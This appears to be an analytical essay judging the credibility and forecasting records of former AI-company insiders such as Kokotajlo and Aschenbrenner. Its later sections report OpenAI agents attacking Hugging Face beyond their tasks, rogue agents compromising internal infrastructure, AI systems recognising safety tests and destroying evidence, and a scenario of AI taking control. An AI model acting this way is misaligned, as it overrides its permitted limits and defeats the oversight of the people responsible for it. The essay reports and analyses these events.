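Guessers who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, guessing about $6 below it, compared with about $3 when they didn't know. But advisers whose conflict was disclosed exaggerated by about $4 more, so the guesses ended up higher than they were without disclosure. Disclosure increased what advisers earned and reduced what guessers earned. The researchers suggested that advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and may also have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

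If people who warn about AI behave the same way, Coxon could publish the size of his OpenAI stake and listeners might still not know how much to discount what he says. His case is harder to judge than the coin-jar case because it isn't clear whether a warning raises or lowers the value of his shares.

The experiment leaves out several things that would help a real audience. The guessers had one adviser and could not examine the jar, while people who read Aschenbrenner's essay can check his figures and look for critics with different interests. The student advisers also could not change the incentive they were given. In later experiments, reported in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who had to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid having one. Disclosure may therefore do more good by persuading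 warners to sell their shares than by helping listeners correct for the bias.

### What the fund's returns prove

When the essay came out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had worked at OpenAI, thought it made the case that the world hadn't come close to "pricing in" AI (Fortune, 2025). The fund's gains are good evidence that he was right about the market in 2024. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) gives returns of 33% and 56% for the last two quarters of 2025. Together with the fund's other reported returns, these imply that $100 invested at the start of 2025 was worth about $305 a year later, $1,640 at the end of June 2026 and, after one of the largest trading losses in history, $575 at the end of September.

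Those gains came from predicting that companies would spend far more on AI than investors expected. An investor could have predicted that without believing in superintelligence. The fund also owned shares in many companies, but nearly all of them depended on the same boom, so its returns were closer to one very large successful bet than to dozens of separate ones.

Share prices can also rise because a belief is spreading, whether or not it is true. Cassidy compares the AI boom to the stages of a speculative mania that the historian Charles Kindleberger described. A new technology excites investors, easy credit feeds the excitement and latecomers rush in. Overextended investors then fall into distress, and finally everyone tries to sell. Cassidy thinks Aschenbrenner's troubles may be a sign that AI is moving from mania to distress. If so, some of the fund's earlier gains came from the mania.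 Cowen is calmer about the loss, and points out in The Free Press that Amazon and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst, so even a crash in AI shares would not show that the technology had failed.

Borrowing makes the returns even harder to interpret. Suppose a share falls from $100 to $75 and then climbs to $150. An investor who predicted the rise and used only their own money gains 50%. One who made the same prediction but borrowed three dollars for every dollar of their own loses everything at $75, before the recovery. Borrowing also increased the fund's gains, so admirers who blame it for the July loss should give the forecast less credit for the profits too.

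Prices jumped once Citadel had taken over the shares, which suggests that the loss had little to do with new evidence about AI. Sosnick (2026) estimates in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* that Citadel probably gained at least 10% in less than a day. The prospects for AI can't have changed that much overnight, but investors had stopped worrying about a forced seller.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, reached a similar conclusion. *Damodaran on Situational Awareness* (Knab, 2026) reports his view that the problem was how strong conviction affects the size of a bet, not the bet on AI itself.

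The loss does count against Aschenbrenner's judgement of how certain he should be. In 2024 he told Patel that the fund had to survive a few wrong calls, such as a year in which AI stagnated. The fund nearly failed after about two bad weeks, in a year when AI was advancing quickly. He has since blamed an "arrogant West Coast attitude" and said that "the market humbled us". Because he was so overconfident about how far prices could fall, he may also be overconfident about superintelligence in 2028. That is a reason to consider a wider range of dates than he does, both earlier and later.

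## What insiders know, and how their forecasts have fared

A former employee's knowledge and past accuracy are better evidence of whether their warning is right than their losses or profits. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both published forecasts with dates, and enough time has passed to grade some of their claims.

### Three kinds of inside knowledge

People who work at AI companies may know unpublished facts, such as how an unreleased model behaves or that managers broke a promise. Their work probably also improves their judgement of what public facts imply. It helps much less with their opinions about the distant future, such as what an AI far smarter than any person would do, because nobody has seen that future.

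A study from autumn 2026 drew on information that outsiders don't have. METR, the nonprofit that examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack, spent 11 weeks assessing whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method.

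Readers cannot check most of what insiders know. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it removed information that could help other AI developers. Some Anthropic researchers had presumably seen that evidence for months.

The best-known warners revealed few facts of this sort:

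- **Kokotajlo** exposed OpenAI's exit agreement, which was about the company's treatment of staff and not about the danger of AI. His forecasts rely mainly on public evidence.
- **Aschenbrenner** described weak security at OpenAI from experience, but said that his essay used public information and San Francisco gossip.
- **Coxon** told the public that AI researchers feared extinction, which Hubinger confirmed for Anthropic. His prediction that the company would cut corners was an opinion about the future.
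- **Selsam** also argued mostly from public evidence, but he added an observation from his own work at OpenAI. He barely looked at raw code any more and struggled to engage deeply with the AI's explanations, in a passage that Kokotajlo (2026) quoted in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*.

Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They probably knew more unpublished facts about a dangerous incident than any of these four did, and few of those facts have become public.

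Unpublished facts also go out of date quickly. In August 2026, more than two years after Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit he leads, published new forecasts. Even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's own assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more that November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that METR's findings implied a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Anthropic's staff could see this speed-up at work, but it badly surprised Kokotajlo.

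Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, had little sympathy for people who needed METR's visit to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their pace. But companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress, so it was sensible to give more weight to outsiders who had seen the data.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed and before he joined OpenAI. It describes, year by year, how AI might progress. He wrote his best guess for one year, then asked what would plausibly happen next.

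Daniel Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he was "just reasoning through the implications of the technology that was already available". He reasoned that models that predicted text well could be trained as chatbots, which could then write notes to themselves and search the web to get better answers. Several AI agents could also divide up a task and review one another's work. He called such groups "bureaucracies", and companies now sell them as agents.

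*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of the essay's claims about 2022 to 2024, rating 19 correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. Accuracy was lower for later years, falling from 7 of 9 claims correct for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader spent only about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors. The exact totals therefore mean little, but the essay clearly did well for something written before most people had used a chatbot.

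The table includes some of its main claims, along with claims from his later work.

| Claim | Written | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue covers training costs of over $100 million | 2021 | 2023 | Borne out |
| The US restricts chip exports to China | 2021 | 2024 | Borne out, but in 2022 |
| The chip shortage eases | 2021 | 2024 | Failed |
| Companies focus on running models for longer, not on making them bigger | 2021 | 2025 | Borne out |
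| Useful AI assistants arrive | 2021 | 2026 | Borne out |
| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into political camps | 2021 | 2026 | Failed |
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 2025 | Mid-2025 | Failed: 74.5% |
| OpenAI's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year | 2025 | Late 2025 | Borne out: about $20 billion |
| China merges its leading AI projects | 2025 | Mid-2026 | Apparently failed |
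| AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent | 2025 | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| AI automates AI research (about a 50% chance) | September 2026 | End of 2028 | Not yet due |

He sometimes predicted a result correctly but was wrong about how it would happen. He expected companies to create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. The companies instead trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. He told Collier that he had not worked out how expensive it would be for an AI to process video games, or how little revenue this would bring.

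His failed forecasts were mostly about how fast factories would be built and how people and institutions would react to AI. He said he had "basically missed this" on propaganda, though he thought the effect might be larger than anyone could measure. When Collier asked how much the essay should raise her confidence in his later forecasts, he replied, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

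### *AI 2027* and its changing dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to tell a much more frightening story. In it, a leading company automates coding early in 2027, then AI research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. In one of the two endings, AI takes control from humanity. The scenario drew on trends, war games, expert comments and "experience at OpenAI", so inside knowledge may have helped a little.

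Many readers took "AI 2027" to mean that AGI would more likely than not arrive by 2027. In November 2025 its authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance, were somewhat later. A forecaster can think AGI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year and still expect it to come later.

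In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. Coding benchmarks and the value of AI companies had grown more slowly than predicted, while revenue had grown slightly faster. The scenario put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the AI Futures Project estimated that the real lead was two months at most.

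By August, with more data, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. They called public interest in AI their biggest error, because a survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They have an incentive to grade themselves generously, but they published their individual predictions and several embarrassing mistakes.

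Their expected dates moved much more than these grades did.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 most likely; median somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Automated coding | Median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coding | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coding | Median of November 2027 |
| September 2026 | Automated AI research | About 50% by the end of 2028 |
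| November 2026 | Automated AI research | Likely in 2027 |

Automated coding here means a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Automated research is harder to reach, since the company would have to prefer its AI to the world's best human researchers.

Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something new, and these forecasters moved theirs in both directions. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change to faster progress on long coding tasks and the quality of a new Claude model. But the median for automated coding moved by about two years between December and August, and METR's report on a single company then had a large effect on the forecasts for automated research. Because the forecasts shift this much, a listener should treat any one of these dates as a rough guess.

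### The dispute over the *AI 2027* model

In June 2025 a pseudonymous writer called titotal criticized the mathematics of the model behind the scenario. The model extended a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In one version, each doubling of that length took less time than the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time. Infinitely many doublings would then take 5 ÷ 0.1, or 50 months. After that, AI could complete tasks of any length, whether it started with tasks that take people an hour or a second. titotal objected that there was too little evidence for such a curve, and that a forecast should depend more on what AI can do today.

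In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project admits a few mistakes but rejects most of the criticism, including the verdict that the model was bad. A graph the group had shared contained an error. When the group later checked, coding ability had advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from its model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph.

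They replaced the model that December. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the new model put full coding automation three to five years later, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. METR's findings suggest that this change went too far. titotal may therefore have been right that the original model was poorly supported, even if its dates prove more accurate than the new model's.

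### The Senate testimony

Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that AI companies were starting to train AI to do the whole research process. He said it was unclear when they would succeed, adding, "I personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028". This forecast was about automated AI research, not superintelligence or disaster, and did not depend on what the resulting systems would do.

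About a thousand AI agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, and he feared that a company that automated its research might have hundreds of times as many. Its human staff would be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, relying on explanations the AIs wrote. Like Selsam, he thought that safety tests would reveal less as AI systems learned to recognise them. He added that the systems' written reasoning was becoming less informative and that their hacking skills could help them destroy evidence of misbehaviour.

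Some of his testimony was about unpublished facts. He said that there had been several groups of rogue agents, that one had "seriously compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure", and that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one incident, for six days. He had left the company long before, so he must have learned this from other people or published accounts.

He asked for much more openness from AI companies and for limits on the computing power they use to automate research. By recent estimates, he said, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and he suggested 10% as an example of a lower share. To check whether companies that promise to slow down are doing so, he proposed looking at whether their progress towards automated research falls below its earlier trend.

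### Aschenbrenner's essay

Several people have graded the essay that Aschenbrenner turned into an investment fund. Nathan Delisle's *Situational Awareness: A One-Year Retrospective* (2025) found that the essay's estimates "mostly check out" on public data. *How did Leo do* (2026), which the AI model Claude researched and largely wrote for Jamie Harris, was more critical of the essay's claims about revenue. The most recent assessment, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), is by someone who runs a website that tracks the predictions and who also used Claude for much of the research. The table follows these assessments and adds the essay's claim about leaked secrets.

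| Claim in June 2024 | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | Yearly to 2027 | Roughly borne out so far |
| AI outperforms college graduates at knowledge work | 2025–26 | Borne out on benchmarks |
| AI spending accelerates towards trillions of dollars | Through 2030 | Ahead of his figures so far |
| AI revenue reaches a rate of $100 billion a year | Mid-2026 | Failed |
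| Open models, which anyone can download, fade | No date | Failed so far |
| Key research secrets leak to China | June 2026 | Unknown |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| The US government starts an AGI project | 2027–28 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence | By 2030 | Not yet due |

The miss on revenue was fairly small: the most generous estimate in March 2026 was $60 billion, and Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of about $68 billion by the third quarter. The claim about open models was further off. In mid-2026 the best Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the leading American systems and much cheaper. A commenter on the scorecard called this a miss but not a clear one, arguing that open models were still far behind the leading ones and that investors evidently expected secret models to keep an advantage. But Aschenbrenner wanted America to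 guard its algorithms because he thought this would keep rivals far behind, and a lead of a few months is much less useful.

Aschenbrenner's energy forecasts have done well. He argued that only natural gas could power the largest American data centres in time, despite the biggest technology companies' climate pledges. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that Meta has since ordered ten gas plants for one site. He also advised America against building such data centres in the Gulf, asking, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" OpenAI and its partners have ignored that advice and are building one there, but this doesn't make his forecasts wrong.

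The essay's security forecast is the hardest to grade. It warned that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended without public proof of such a theft, but a successful one could remain secret. His description of the companies as insecure has better support. *AI 2027* had expected the leading company to be safe from criminal gangs and disloyal staff by mid-2026, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that standard, partly because they could not yet protect themselves against AI agents.

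AGI by 2027 is still possible. The scorecard's objection in mid-2026 was that nobody had shown AI doing research independently from start to finish. METR has since reported the speed-up at Anthropic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure, so graders may disagree about this forecast even after its date has passed.

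### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm

Nearly all the successful forecasts in both tables concern what AI can do, what it costs or what it earns. Forecasts of harm also depend on what AI systems will try to do, how well companies can control them and how governments react. Kokotajlo's record is weaker on such reactions. For example, he expected propaganda to transform politics by now and China to make AI a national priority.

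Some of his forecasts about AI misbehaviour have come true. The 2021 essay correctly predicted that by 2025 researchers would set up situations in which an AI could gain by treachery, and that people would argue over the confusing results. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though, as he told the Senate, they knew this went beyond their tasks. But none of these events was a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

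A listener who trusts Kokotajlo's record might accept a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. If they think there is a 60% chance that people would then lose control of AI, the overall chance of losing control this way is 30%, but if they think it is 5%, the overall chance is 2.5%. This twelvefold difference comes entirely from the estimate of how likely people are to lose control once AI research is automated, which no past forecast has tested.

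### The discussion with Ege Erdil

In November 2026 Kokotajlo discussed these questions with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects slower progress than he does. Working at a leading AI company therefore does not lead everyone to the same forecast.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips or new data. In that scenario, better AI finds more efficient ways to use the same computers, which produces still better AI, and the cycle repeats until years of progress take only months. Erdil told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that the evidence was too weak to give this more than a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. He argued that AI would probably automate the whole research process in 2027, and that many of its current weaknesses, such as needing so much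 data to learn, would then disappear quickly.

They also differed over how kindly powerful AI would treat people, and whether it is reassuring that today's systems mostly seem nice. Neither man has a track record on these questions. When Patel suggested that Kokotajlo expected everyone to be dead within a few years, Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people would probably lose control of AI unless companies slowed down substantially.

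Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. Both thought the world needed a serious plan, and that America should stop antagonising China if it might need a treaty. Erdil has also moved towards earlier dates. He once said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI would be able to do every remote job by around 2045. His median forecast for full automation is now 2040, though the two milestones may differ.

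Events by late 2029 will not settle which of them is the better forecaster. If we take Kokotajlo's probability of rapid self-improvement by then as 50% and Erdil's as 15%, Kokotajlo gave about 3.3 times as much probability as Erdil to it happening, and Erdil gave 1.7 times as much as Kokotajlo to it not happening. Erdil's predictions for 2027 can be checked sooner. He expects AI that can beat any video game on the large online games shop Steam, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

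### Comparison with outsiders

It is hard to find outsiders who forecast the same things at the same time. The closest match is a survey of predictions about AI's progress in 2025, which Lifland and Kokotajlo compare with their own forecasts in *AI 2027*. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on this test. The respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half, while *AI 2027* was only about 10% too low on OpenAI's. This slightly favors the former insider's team, though most of its members had not worked at an AI company.

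Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson made influential forecasts while working for a charitable foundation. According to a passage quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they came close on spending and the price of computing power but expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Aschenbrenner's figure, a threefold gain each year, is equal to a 200% improvement. His job may have helped him here, because companies keep their best algorithms secret, but he also had four more years of evidence than Cotra, whose forecast was from 2020.

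Outsiders have also moved closer to the insiders' dates. Within a year, Patel went from expecting superintelligence to take most of a decade to expecting it by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Mowshowitz puts the chance of automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. These views are only partly independent, since Patel thanks someone who co-wrote *AI 2027* for helping with his essay. Even where forecasters agree, their forecasts can't be confirmed before the dates arrive.

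What the warners gave up or gained has no visible link to the accuracy of their forecasts. Kokotajlo wrote his most successful forecast before he had any OpenAI equity to lose. Aschenbrenner, who stood to make a fortune, was right about the spending that his fund bet on but too optimistic about revenue. A desire for profit could explain that optimism, but so could ordinary error, and two people are too few to show a pattern. Both also expected a more determined Chinese push towards AGI than anyone has yet seen. That mistake more likely came from the small group of people they both talked to than from what they stood to gain or lose.
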